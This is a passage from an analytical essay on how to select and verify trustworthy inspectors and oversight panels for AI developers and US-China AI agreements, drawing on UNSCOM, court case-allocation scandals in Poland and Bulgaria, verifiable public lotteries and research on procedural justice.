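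UNSCOM found and destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. Iraq repeatedly complained that UNSCOM's American staff were spies, and expelled the American inspectors for a time in November 1997. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and never returned. In early 1999, The Washington Post reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, partly without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees.

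The reports gave Iraq a grievance that other governments could not dismiss, and they made it hard to tell whether a particular inspection served the UN or Washington. They did not show that UNSCOM's findings about weapons were wrong. The spying was also not the only cause of UNSCOM's end, since disputes over access and sanctions had already damaged it.

A right to refuse inspectors would have given Iraq some protection, but it would also have let Iraq exclude the experts best at finding hidden weapons. It might not have stopped the eavesdropping either, because an inspector's CV doesn't show who will read the data from their equipment. Employing inspectors directly, checking their equipment and controlling where their data goes would address the problem more precisely than a veto on individuals.

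### Inspectors whom the United States and China would both accept

Under an agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI development, each side would fear both that the other was cheating and that inspectors would steal its methods. Inspectors at a uranium plant mostly measure material, but examining a training run could show them how to repeat it.

Neither the United States nor China has given nuclear inspectors much freedom. An American law, *22 USC 8162*, bars inspectors from countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism and requires government staff to accompany the others at all times. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States can invoke a national security exemption from its additional inspection agreement with the IAEA, while China's version gives inspectors no physical access to any facility. Both countries are recognised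 nuclear powers and accept these inspections voluntarily, so they might accept more in return for real limits on a rival. Their record still suggests that they would use any right of refusal freely.

Suppose an agency has 60 inspectors, with 20 from the United States and its allies, 20 from China and its partners, and 20 from elsewhere. If each side refuses everyone from the other's group, only the 20 from elsewhere remain. They may be enough in number but include few of the best-qualified people. For example, if 12 of the 60 have worked on the most advanced models, and 10 of those come from the two rival groups, the agency keeps only 2 of the 12.

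Each side could send its own inspectors to the other. Each government would then hear from people it trusts, but the inspected side would face the greatest risk of spying. As a compromise, mixed teams of an American, a Chinese and a third-country inspector could visit each site together and all sign the measurements, so that no inspector could invent or hide a violation alone. They would still have to agree on what the measurements meant.

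The two sides could also limit when they can refuse people and how many they can refuse. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which has not come into force, states accept a list of inspectors in advance and then issue visas within 48 hours of an application. An AI agreement could copy this to prevent either side from learning what an inspection is about and then objecting to the people best able to carry it out. It could also cap refusals within each specialism. If 12 inspectors had experience of advanced models and each side could refuse at most a quarter of them, at least 6 would remain acceptable to both.

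Technology might reduce the number of people who need access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six ways to check compliance. Three use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A device that reports only whether a data centre has broken an agreed limit would reveal much less than an inspector who walks around it. But much of this equipment does not exist yet, and both governments would need experts they trusted to confirm that the devices had no hidden functions. UNSCOM's history suggests that they would check this very carefully.

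### Deadlock, cost and people without a seat

The IAEA's model agreement deals with deadlock in two different ways. Disputes about what the agreement means go to three arbitrators. If a party has not appointed its arbitrator within 30 days, or the arbitrators cannot agree on a chair within another 30, either party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment, so a party cannot block the tribunal by refusing to take part. But if a state keeps refusing inspectors, the matter goes to the board, which has no deadline and need not act, so the state can delay for as long as the board tolerates it.

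A fallback appointer can also change how the parties bargain. If the developer expects the fallback to choose a friendlier chair than the outsiders would accept, it can just wait 30 days. The two sides therefore need to agree on the fallback before either knows which disputes will arise. Veto-rank and shortlisting avoid this problem because they always produce a winner, provided both sides take part and someone trustworthy draws up the list.

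Ranking five names costs far less than paying the people chosen. Peinhardt and Miller cite an average of about $200,000 per case for arbitrators at the World Bank's investment tribunal. Nine members at that rate would cost $1.8 million per investigation. If each side had to pay its own appointees, a campaign group might be unable to afford members as good as the developer's. A common fund, like the one in Gujarat, would remove this disadvantage and make members less dependent on the side that appointed them.

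All these methods are designed to satisfy the parties, whose interests may differ from other people's. In the example of the five experts, both sides put E last, perhaps because E is incompetent. But if the two sides were the American and Chinese governments, E might be the most thorough inspector on the list, whom neither wanted in its own laboratories. If veto-rank and shortlisting kept E out, they would be working as intended, but a third country that feared both governments' AI systems would be worse off.

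Rogers makes a related criticism of the usual defence that party appointment gives the parties confidence. In a 2017 survey that Rogers cites, 79% of respondents thought that it did. Such figures don't measure the confidence of other people whom a ruling affects. In an experiment by Marceddu and Ortolani, critics of investment arbitration preferred permanent judges to temporary arbitrators. Rogers objects that Marceddu and Ortolani recruited mainly critics and described the permanent court as one that decides human rights cases, which might have made it more attractive regardless of who appointed its judges.

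An AI panel could let more groups appoint members. If the developer, a parliament and a coalition of campaigners each named 3 of the 9 members, no group could form a majority alone. If the developer named 3 allies and the other 6 members were impartial, the panel would pass an unsafe system 34% of the time, compared with 67% when the developer names 4 allies and everyone else is impartial. That is still worse than the 26% for a simple lottery, because the developer is guaranteed 3 allies.

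Adding vetoes is riskier than adding seats, because three groups that could each refuse 20 of the 60 candidates might leave nobody to appoint. The UN's all-or-nothing vote on its AI panel had the opposite fault, since voters could not reject one candidate without rejecting the whole panel. Most of the people who depend on a panel will have neither a seat nor a veto, however the organiser divides them, and can judge the selection only by what the organiser publishes about it.

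## Publishing the procedure and proving it was followed

An organiser can publish the rules for choosing a panel, the interests of the people chosen, and evidence that lets outsiders check the result. The European Commission publishes the rules and the members' interests for its scientific panel, but outsiders cannot check why it chose those 60 experts over others.

Published rules give outsiders little protection if they contain broad exceptions. Hungary's supreme court has a published scheme for assigning cases to judges, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023), a human rights group, found that it leaves a court leader many ways to pick a particular judge. An AI panel's rules might let the appointer replace members after a lottery "to fill gaps in expertise". In the running example, if the appointer knows who the allies are and can replace 2 of the 9 members, the chance of an allied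 majority rises from 3.6% to 40%.

### "Random" systems that outsiders could not check

Since January 2018, Poland's Ministry of Justice has assigned court cases to judges with a program called SLPS, which is supposed to choose at random. The Moje Państwo Foundation, which campaigns for open government, spent four years in court to find out how the program worked. The ministry lost and published 46 pages of text and diagrams, according to the foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021).

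Jan Żankowski, an engineer who read them for the foundation, could follow the method but thought people would still have good reason for doubt. The ministry could run altered code, use a poor source of random numbers, or repeat a draw until it liked the result. He argued that outsiders also need to see the inputs, such as the list of judges, and that the randomness should come from a public source such as a lottery. He also asked who operated the "Exclude from the draw" control mentioned in the document, and under what rules.

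The foundation's victory did not cover the program's source code. Mazur's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* points out that Poland's top administrative court left open whether the code is public information. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* reports that a lower court in Warsaw, in a case about the code itself, ruled that it is not. The lower court reasoned that professional bodies, not society, should check the government's tools. Few citizens can read code, but when a professional body did check SLPS, its findings were hardly reassuring. Mazur quotes Poland's audit office as finding that defects had kept the system from achieving random and even allocation by the end of the audit.

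None of this proves that anyone rigged a case. In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, citing IT specialists, alleged that one person in the ministry had been able to decide which judge got which case. 300polityka's *SLPS was called a "ziobrolotek" by judges and caused chaos* (2025) gives the judges' nickname for the system, a pun on a lottery and the name of an earlier minister, Zbigniew Ziobro. Żurek serves in a rival government and has a political interest in the charge, but the secrecy makes it hard for anyone to refute. Under Żurek's plan, a lottery would choose only the lead judge on a three-judge panel, and the head of the court department would choose the other two by a set procedure instead of at random.

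A fair draw can also follow an unfair removal. In the Rowicz case, the administrators of a Warsaw court released a judge from cases already assigned to her, and SLPS drew a replacement. The court that referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice believed the release broke national rules. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* argues that a draw can disguise an irregular removal because the final result looks random. In March 2026 an adviser to the EU court proposed that administrators should need stated criteria and reasons to take cases from a judge, but that random assignment was acceptable with safeguards.

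On 15 October 2026, the court accepted judges drawn in this way as an independent and impartial tribunal where the first judge had asked to be released, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026). It also said SLPS should operate under transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. An AI panel needs the same protection against removals, because an appointer who can dismiss members at will can repeat fair draws until allies have a majority.

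The evidence of manipulation is stronger in Bulgaria. Journalists at Bivol found that Sofia City Court's supposedly random system had assigned one lay juror to 24 of 27 cases heard by the court's deputy chair. Even if that juror had a 50% chance of being assigned to each case, the chance of getting 24 or more would be about 1 in 40,000, and it would be far lower in a draw among many jurors. Bivol says that an inspection by the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversees Bulgaria's courts, confirmed its evidence. The figures show that the allocation was not random, but they don't show who interfered or why.

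The same court had to choose a judge for the insolvency of Corporate Commercial Bank, but the council never received the record of the initial selection. The court blamed its internet connection. BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System* reports that the council found no evidence for this explanation. The record may have gone missing innocently, but outsiders can't tell whether someone threw away an unwelcome result.

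Bulgarian judges demanded new software, and the country later adopted a centralised system. In April 2020, prosecutors opened an investigation after an audit found serious security flaws in the new system. A user with access to one court could allocate cases in another, and the logs contained signs that someone had tried to manipulate the system (Prosecutor's Office of Bulgaria's *Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opens an investigational proceeding* (2020)).

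Bulgaria used a method that is much easier to watch when it chose who would investigate the prosecutor general, an especially sensitive decision. Officials drew lots among 22 judges with the media present, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Judges and prosecutors to conduct checks and investigate one another*.

### A lottery that spectators can follow

Drawing names from a drum works well if there are no quotas. With quotas, most sets of nine names may break at least one, so an organiser normally needs software to find a panel that meets them all. Spectators then see only the list of names the software produces.

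Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, propose returning the final choice to a physical lottery. The organiser uses software to prepare 1,000 panels that satisfy the quotas, numbers them from 000 to 999, and publishes a list of who is on each, with codes in place of names. Three lottery balls, one for each digit, then determine the winning panel. A candidate who appears on 150 of the panels has a 15% chance of a seat, and anyone can check this by counting. Organisers in Michigan used much the same method to choose a citizens' assembly in 2020.

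Drawing from a list of only 1,000 panels could make volunteers' chances of a seat less equal. Flanigan and colleagues tested this on 11 real pools of volunteers from seven organisations, comparing their lotteries with the fairest ones possible. The lowest chance any volunteer had fell by at most 0.21 percentage points. Baharav and Flanigan found that their Goldilocks rule also loses little or nothing when an organiser converts it into such a list.

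Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that spectators cannot tell whether the listed chances are the fairest possible. Quotas sometimes make a person almost certain of a seat, and a dishonest organiser could arrange the same for a friend.

An organiser can capture a panel even if every candidate has an equal chance of selection. Suppose the organiser in the running example secretly favours the developer. It puts 5 allies on each of 450 panels and none on the other 550, and arranges the names so that every candidate appears on 150 panels. Anyone can confirm by counting that each of the 60 candidates has a 15% chance of selection, but the chance of an allied majority is 45%. In a list of 1,000 panels drawn at random, only about 36 would have an allied majority.

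Outsiders could notice this by counting how many panels each pair of candidates shares. Any two allies would appear together on about 43 panels, compared with about 20 for two candidates on a list drawn up honestly. A high count doesn't prove cheating, because selection software also tends to put some people together when it is used honestly. The organiser can avoid suspicion by giving every valid panel an equal chance of being on the list, as in the method of de Azevedo and Gölz, and by letting outsiders repeat the computation.

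### A draw that anyone can repeat

A computer draw can be as easy to check as a physical one if it uses no secret information. The organiser of an AI panel could proceed as follows:

1. It freezes the pool by giving each of the 60 candidates a number and saving the list as a file.
2. It publishes the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a standard program computes from the contents. One widely used program, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two files with the same one.
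3. It names a random number that somebody else will publish later, such as the result of a particular national lottery draw.
4. It publishes the rule that will turn this number into a panel.
5. Once the number is out, anyone can apply the rule to the list and see who has won a seat.

For example, suppose there are 6 candidates for 2 seats and the public number turns out to be 4,817. The rule multiplies the public number by each candidate's number, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder. The two candidates with the lowest remainders get the seats.

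| Candidate | 4,817 × candidate's number | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,817 | 70 | Third reserve |
| 2 | 9,634 | 39 | First reserve |
| 3 | 14,451 | 8 | Member |
| 4 | 19,268 | 78 | Last reserve |
| 5 | 24,085 | 47 | Second reserve |
| 6 | 28,902 | 16 | Member |

If members drop out, the reserves replace them in the order 2, 5, 1, 4.

Simple remainders follow patterns that a real draw should avoid. For example, candidate 6's remainder here is twice candidate 3's. A real draw would join the public number to each candidate's number, compute the fingerprint of the result, and sort the candidates by fingerprint.

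The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has long used this kind of draw to pick the voting members of the committee that nominates its leaders. The draw addresses Żankowski's worry about altered code, because outsiders can run their own program instead of the organiser's. But it doesn't show how the organiser assembled the pool. If half the candidates are the organiser's allies, a verifiable draw still gives those allies a majority half the time.

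### Attacks that remain

The table lists ways to cheat in the running example. The percentages assume that the person cheating can recognise allies and that nobody has put the defence in place.

| Attack | Chance of an allied majority | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Renumber the candidates after seeing the random number | 100% | Publish the list's fingerprint first |
| Repeat the draw secretly, up to 20 times | 52% | Name a single future random number in advance |
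| Persuade 5 impartial members to withdraw | 24% | Obtain candidates' consent before the draw, publish every withdrawal, and bar those who withdraw from working for the developer |
| Choose the replacements when 2 members happen to leave | 23% | Fix the rule for replacements before the draw |

Żankowski suggested share prices as an alternative to a lottery for generating the random number, but a trader who moved a closing price by one cent would change the whole result. A lottery draw in front of witnesses is harder to influence. The organiser should say in advance what happens if the lottery is cancelled, so that it can't use the confusion to choose a more convenient number.

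Two governments that distrust each other's lotteries could produce the number together. Each picks a secret number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, then both reveal their numbers and add them up. Neither can predict the total if the other chose at random. But whichever government reveals second learns the total first, and might refuse to reveal its own number. If a refusal forced one new draw, the risk of an allied majority would rise from 3.6% to about 7%, so the agreement should penalise refusal or name a fallback number.

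Ranking the reserves in the original draw prevents anyone from choosing among them later, but it also shows the developer how many members it must persuade to leave before an ally gets a seat. If each vacancy is instead filled by a new public draw, the developer can't know this in advance. With 4 allies already on the panel, for example, a member it persuaded to leave would have only a 22% chance of being replaced by another ally.

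A published rule can also be too predictable. American bankruptcy courts try to balance judges' workloads, so a judge with a large caseload is less likely to get the next case. The Kelley School of Business describes research finding that sophisticated investors time their filings to influence which judge they get, though small cases still went to judges largely at random. If a regulator balanced AI auditors' workloads this way, a developer could request its audit when the strictest firm was busy. Assigning all the year's audits on one fixed date would prevent this.

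### What disclosing interests achieves

A verifiable draw shows that nobody picked the members, but a member may still have a reason to favour the developer. Public declarations of shares, grants and past jobs help outsiders judge how likely this is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 25 of the 60 candidates have ties to AI companies and 10 of those are allies, while 5 of the other 35 are. If a lottery picks a panel of 9, the chance of an allied majority is 22% when declarations show that all the members have such ties and 0.04% when they show that none do.

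Declarations are much less informative when an appointer picks the members. A developer that knows who its allies are can appoint 5 allies who have no ties to disclose, and all of them can truthfully say so.

Disclosure also leaves the conflict of interest in place, and may make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to guess the value of coins in jars seen briefly from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know this, and about $24 if they did.

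The guessers discounted the advice once they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who didn't know about it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the expected discount, or may feel that a warning makes biased advice more acceptable.

The students were strangers with no professional reputation to protect, so the effect on AI experts could well be smaller. But outsiders, like the guessers, know that a conflict exists and cannot look closely at the evidence. Even experts may struggle to adjust for a conflict they know about. In a 2019 trial at a medical journal, John, Loewenstein and colleagues gave some peer reviewers the authors' declarations of interest and withheld them from others. The declarations did not detectably change the reviewers' ratings of the papers.

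Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. In experiments by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, so that they had nothing to declare. An AI oversight panel could announce early that it will publish members' interests, which would give candidates time to sell shares or refuse consulting work. Candidates cannot undo an old friendship or a former job, so the panel would still need to exclude members with close ties of that sort from the relevant cases.

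### The costs of naming members

Named members of an AI panel may face harassment, and foreign intelligence services may target them for what they know about advanced models. Once members are named, lobbyists also know which 5 people they need to win over. Courts have faced similar dangers. In 1977 a New York judge kept the names of the jurors in the trial of the drug trafficker Leroy Barnes secret, even from the lawyers.

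Keeping members' names secret does less to protect an AI panel from the developer. Members who examine the developer's systems and question its staff will usually have to meet them, so the developer, which has the strongest motive to lobby, will know who the members are anyway. Withholding the names would then mainly keep them from journalists and critics, who might notice a suspicious tie. Publishing a log of every contact between members and the developer would address lobbying more directly.

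If members face serious danger, the organiser can delay naming them and still prove that the draw was fair. It adds a long secret code to the list of candidates before publishing the fingerprint, so nobody can test guesses about who is on the list. The public draw selects candidates by number only. After the panel reports, the organiser releases the list and the code, and anyone can check that the names match the numbers. But outsiders cannot object to a member until the work is finished. In the meantime, a body that outsiders trust could check the members' interests, if the two sides can agree on one.

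Replacing names with codes is less useful when the field is small. If a declaration describes a Brazilian cryptographer who used to run security at a particular AI company, colleagues will know who it is. The transparent lottery has the same problem if its list shows each candidate's traits alongside their code.

Detailed declarations may also put off good candidates. As with other refusals, this makes an allied majority more likely if allies are more willing to serve. Asking for less private detail would reduce this risk. Outsiders need to know that a member owns shares in the developer and roughly what the shares are worth, but not the member's home address or children's names. A confidential reviewer could check the full records and publish only the relevant ties.

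## Whether a fair procedure persuades people who distrust the institution

An outsider who repeats a public draw and gets the same nine names has good reason to trust the panel a little more. But people sometimes ignore good reasons for trust and respond to bad ones. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people react to the procedures of courts and citizens' assemblies, and their results are indirect evidence of how people might react to an AI panel.

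### What makes a procedure seem fair

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran laboratory experiments, mostly with students, comparing two kinds of trial. In an adversarial trial, each side has a lawyer who presents its evidence. In their version of an inquisitorial trial, a single investigator gathers the evidence for both sides.

*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers led 111 male students to believe that they had been accused of wrongdoing they knew they hadn't committed, and later told them the verdict. The students thought the adversarial trial was fairer and rated its verdict as more accurate and less biased.

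Those students were defendants, whereas people who hear about an AI panel are more like spectators. In a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book, Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment that tested both groups. It separated three features of an adversarial trial: having two lawyers instead of one, having each lawyer work for a client, and letting the client choose the lawyer. Each feature raised defendants' satisfaction by about the same amount. Spectators were more satisfied when there were two lawyers, but they did not care whom the lawyers worked for or who chose them. If this holds for AI panels, the public may pay less attention than it should to who appoints the panel.

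Diamond and Zeisel warn against applying such results directly to real courts. The experiments used students, and their inquisitorial trials were more extreme than European ones, where both sides have lawyers.

In *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, the psychologist Tom Tyler used interviews with people who had appeared in traffic and misdemeanour courts. Their opinions of judges and courts depended mainly on whether they thought the procedure and the result had been fair. Once Tyler accounted for these judgments of fairness, how the case had ended explained nothing more. Losing could still have mattered to defendants, because people who lose may be more likely to call the result unfair. *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* reports that fairness also mattered to defendants facing serious charges in three cities.

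Fairness seems to affect what people do as well as what they tell interviewers. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of research, including a study of American litigants who could accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Their choice was more closely related to how fair they found the hearing than to how much the arbitrator awarded.

People in such cases care especially about having a chance to tell their side of the story and being treated with respect. An AI oversight panel can offer these to the developer's staff and perhaps a few witnesses, but most outsiders will never deal with it. A fair procedure would therefore probably reassure them less than the research on courts suggests.

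### Accepting a decision that one opposes

Some experiments on citizens' assemblies study people whose position is closer to that of the outsiders. Much of the research on assemblies concerns their members. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies*, for example, reports that members in Lisbon learned more about the issue through two days of discussion. To study how an assembly affects everyone else, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, surveyed 1,309 Irish citizens online in December 2020 and January 2021. Most Irish voters had already heard of citizens' assemblies because one had helped bring about the legalization of abortion.

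Each respondent read about a proposal to pay every adult €200 a week in place of most other welfare benefits, and said whether they supported it. They then read an invented account of how Ireland decided, which always ended with the result they did not want. In a third of the accounts, there was no assembly. In another third, an assembly took the respondent's side, but parliament or the voters overruled it. In the rest, the assembly opposed the respondent's view, and parliament or the voters followed its advice.

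Respondents then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10. The table gives the average ratings implied by the published results.

| Who made the final decision | What the assembly did | Fairness | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | No assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Supported the respondent; parliament overruled it | 5.0 | 5.6 |
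| Parliament | Opposed the respondent; parliament followed it | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Voters in a referendum | No assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Voters in a referendum | Supported the respondent; voters overruled it | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Voters in a referendum | Opposed the respondent; voters followed it | 6.9 | 7.1 |

On average, an assembly whose advice prevailed raised the fairness rating by about 1 point and willingness to accept by 0.6. An assembly whose advice failed raised the fairness rating by about half a point but had no detectable effect on acceptance. A referendum did more than an assembly, probably because everyone could vote in it. (The effect of the assembly looks different under parliament and under a referendum, but the difference could be chance.)

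The experiment cannot show exactly why an assembly helped less when parliament or the voters overruled it. Respondents given those accounts learned that their fellow citizens had studied the question and agreed with them, but that this had not changed the decision. Outsiders could end up in the same position if an AI panel found a model dangerous and the developer then released it anyway. The Irish results suggest that they would be little more willing to accept the release than if there had been no panel, however fairly the organiser had chosen the panel's members.

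### Lottery, discussion or resemblance

The decision went against every respondent, so the gains cannot come from liking the result. But an assembly combines a lottery, ordinary members, expert briefings and long discussion, and any of these might explain the gains.

A later Irish experiment, with 1,308 people and the same proposal, helps to separate them. Respondents lost again, and the assembly always recommended against them. Every assembly used a lottery and discussion, but some matched the population more closely than others. An assembly that closely matched the population raised both ratings by about 60% of a standard deviation. When people who disagreed with the respondent were overrepresented by 5 percentage points, the gain in perceived fairness was only about half as large. When they were overrepresented by 20 points, there was no gain. Overrepresenting university graduates also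 reduced the gains.

A lottery followed by careful discussion therefore earned no extra trust when the members leaned heavily the other way. This doesn't prove that the lottery was useless, because the experiment didn't include an assembly that matched the population but was hand-picked by an official.

The result is a problem for small panels. If the public is evenly divided about a developer, a panel of 9 can do no better than a 5 to 4 split, which is off by almost 6 points. A simple draw from a large, evenly divided pool would produce a split of 7 to 2 or worse about 18% of the time. A quota on opinions would prevent such lopsided splits. But opinion, the trait whose balance seems to matter most to the public, is also one of the hardest to check, because an ally of the developer can pose as a critic.

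People may also ask whether the members resemble them personally. Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020), in *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, surveyed 1,018 people in Northern Ireland about a real assembly. Its 49 members had met in Belfast for a day in March 2019 to discuss whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. On average, respondents rated the members 6.1 out of 10 for being like them, with similar backgrounds and experiences, and rated politicians 2.5.

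Respondents who rated the assembly's members one point more similar to themselves were, on average, 0.57 points more willing to accept its conclusion, even after Pow and colleagues controlled for whether respondents liked that conclusion. This is a correlation, and people who already approved of assemblies may have been more likely to describe the members as similar to themselves.

Respondents also wanted their opponents to take part. Unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, rated the importance of including nationalists at 7.8 out of 10, and nationalists rated the importance of including unionists at 7.9. Both were only slightly keener to include their own side. Respondents rated the importance of including politicians at 4.3. Critics of an AI developer might similarly accept some panel members who sympathise with it, as long as people who share their worries also have seats.

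### Mixed juries and unwelcome verdicts

Ellis and Diamond (2003), in *Race, Diversity, and Jury Composition*, studied how a jury's make-up affects trust in its verdicts. Abramson (2014), in *Second-Order Diversity Revisited*, describes their experiment, in which people read a summary of a Black defendant's shoplifting trial. The jury was either racially mixed or all of one race, and it either convicted or acquitted.

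People rated the trial as significantly fairer with a mixed jury when the jury convicted, but its make-up made no difference when it acquitted. This makes sense if they were worried about prejudice against the defendant, since a prejudiced jury would be unlikely to acquit. Outsiders in the running example likewise have reason to discount only "safe" findings. A developer that wants people to believe good news about its models therefore has the most to gain from a credible panel.

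A mixed jury made an unwelcome verdict easier to accept, but some procedures may reduce trust among those who lose. *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that people's views of how much truth and justice a legal system provides depended heavily on the outcome when the system was adversarial, but not when it was inquisitorial. This conflicts with the idea that people accept defeat more calmly when they have had an advocate. If the finding applies to AI oversight, a panel whose members openly represent the two sides might lose the trust of whichever side it disappoints. The comparison is loose, though, because advocates in court do not vote on the verdict.

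### People who start out distrustful

The Irish experiment's results are somewhat encouraging about distrustful people. Germann and colleagues compared respondents who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or lower out of 10 with those who rated it at 6 or higher. Nearly all the benefit of the assembly was among the less trusting group. The more trusting group judged the process equally fair with or without an assembly, even when the assembly's advice prevailed. These estimates are less certain than the overall ones because each group had fewer people.

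An assembly is well placed to reassure people who distrust politicians, because its members are not politicians. A panel might likewise reassure outsiders who distrust an AI company if the company had no part in choosing it. The experiment gives no reason to expect this effect if the company picked the panel or wrote the list of candidates.

The respondents also had no particular reason to doubt that the lottery had taken place as described. Real outsiders may hear about a lottery from the organisation they distrust. The Irish results are therefore best read as showing what a fair procedure can achieve once people believe it happened. Public draws and published records could help convince people of that, but the experiment did not test these measures.

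A fair procedure may do little to persuade people who have already made up their minds. MacCoun describes experiments by Kees van den Bos, Allan Lind and colleagues, who argue that people use fair treatment to judge an authority's motives when they are unsure of them. Being allowed to speak had less effect on people who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. Someone who is certain that a developer lies will probably learn little from its rules for selecting a panel, but someone who only suspects it may learn more.

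In the same line of research, procedure also mattered less to people who learned the outcome before they learned how it was reached. An appointer should therefore explain its selection process before the panel reports, which it would also need to do to show that it had not changed the rules later.

Distrustful groups still care about procedure. MacCoun cites a survey by Tyler and Huo that compared young men from ethnic minorities with the general population. In both groups, satisfaction with legal authorities depended far more on how fair people thought the procedure was than on whether they got the result they wanted.

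### Experts, companies and rival states

None of these experiments varied how an appointer chose AI overseers, and an expert panel lacks one of the main advantages of a citizens' assembly. Pow and colleagues conclude that respondents saw assembly members as similar to themselves mainly because the members were ordinary people. Few members of the public would see nine machine learning specialists that way. An expert panel might gain some of the same trust by including members known to share the critics' concerns, or by letting a citizens' jury examine how it works.

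Companies probably care about procedure too, but they may care more about results. MacCoun reports that litigants with large sums at stake judged hearings much as people with small claims did, and that lawyers' standards were similar to their clients'. In tax audits, however, professional representatives gave the outcome more weight than taxpayers did. A developer's lawyers might respect a careful panel and still resist it if its findings delayed a product.

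In research by Tyler, Huo and Lind, people asked before a decision preferred whichever procedure seemed likely to give them the best result. After the decision, they judged the procedure by how well it had treated them. Developers and campaigners who negotiate selection rules in advance don't yet know the outcome, so each side will probably favour the rules it expects to win under. They may agree more easily if neither side can yet tell which disputes the panel will face.

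The evidence is least encouraging for rival states. In a study of workplace conflicts in the United States and Japan, fair treatment mattered more when both people belonged to the same group, and getting a good result mattered more when they belonged to different groups. Another study found that a fair procedure made most union members more willing to accept their supervisors' decisions, but not those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society.

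American and Chinese officials share even less of a common identity, and their governments would hold them responsible if the other side cheated. An official has to judge whether an inspection team would catch a violation, and may reasonably care little about whether the team seems fair to the public. Chinese people do care about procedure. In one simulated negotiation, fair treatment softened the effect of a bad result more for Chinese participants than for American ones.

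### Trust that a panel does not deserve

If fair procedures make people more willing to accept bad news, institutions can use the appearance of fairness to keep them quiet. MacCoun describes an American plaintiff whose lawyer had settled her case but feared she would refuse the terms because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then agreed to the terms, which the lawyers had worked out before she spoke. An insurance executive also asked MacCoun how to make client meetings more formal, hoping fewer clients would contest their claims.

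In the experiment on lawyers, seeing two lawyers reassured spectators, regardless of who had chosen them. A developer could get a similar effect with the running example's panel of 5 allies and 4 well-known critics. Seeing critics on the panel might reassure the public, even though the allies can outvote them.

The word "lottery" could also mislead people. A "safe" finding from a panel drawn from the original pool should leave an outsider about 79% confident, but only about 57% if the developer has filled half the pool with allies. An outsider who hears that a lottery chose the panel, but not who assembled the pool, cannot tell which figure applies.

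Few people are likely to look into such details. Soon after reading about the invented Irish decision, 22% of respondents could not correctly say whether an assembly had taken part, and 40% misremembered the final decision. A newspaper reader will probably remember even less about an AI panel's quotas.

Resemblance can also be a poor reason for trust. As Pow and colleagues explain, the philosopher Lafont objects that people who took no part in an assembly's discussions have no specific reason to endorse its conclusions. Members who start out as typical citizens may not remain typical, because they learn things that others don't. Pow and colleagues reply that people can reasonably feel represented by members who would respond to new information much as they would themselves. This reply is weaker for AI panels that examine secret evidence, because outsiders cannot check how the members responded.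 A member who shares an outsider's background can also be an ally of the developer.

To test whether people's trust is misplaced, MacCoun suggests comparing the features that win their trust with the features that affect decisions. Racially mixed juries do fairly well on this test. Abramson describes an experiment by Samuel Sommers with mock juries of six. Juries with two Black members discussed the evidence for longer than all-white juries and made about 4 factual errors on average instead of 7, although both kinds of jury were about equally likely to convict.

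Adversarial trials, the procedure that people found fairest, have a more mixed record. In Thibaut and Walker's research, lawyers working for clients presented a more slanted set of facts than a neutral investigator did. But people who started out prejudiced about a case were less influenced by their prejudice when two opposing lawyers presented the case.

The second Irish experiment shows that people withdraw their trust when they are told that an assembly is lopsided, but in practice they may never find out. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had too many well-educated members, and the Irish media seldom discussed this. For AI panels, much would depend on whether critics and journalists could examine the pool and explain its faults to the public.

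An experiment on AI panels could test this directly. People who distrust a developer would read that a panel had found its new model safe. In one version, the developer would have picked the members. In another, a lottery would have drawn them from an independent list, and in a third, from a list that the developer had half filled with its allies. If both lotteries raised trust by the same amount, people would be responding to the word "lottery" without considering who was on the list. Giving some readers a short warning from a critic would show how easily they could learn to tell the two lotteries apart.
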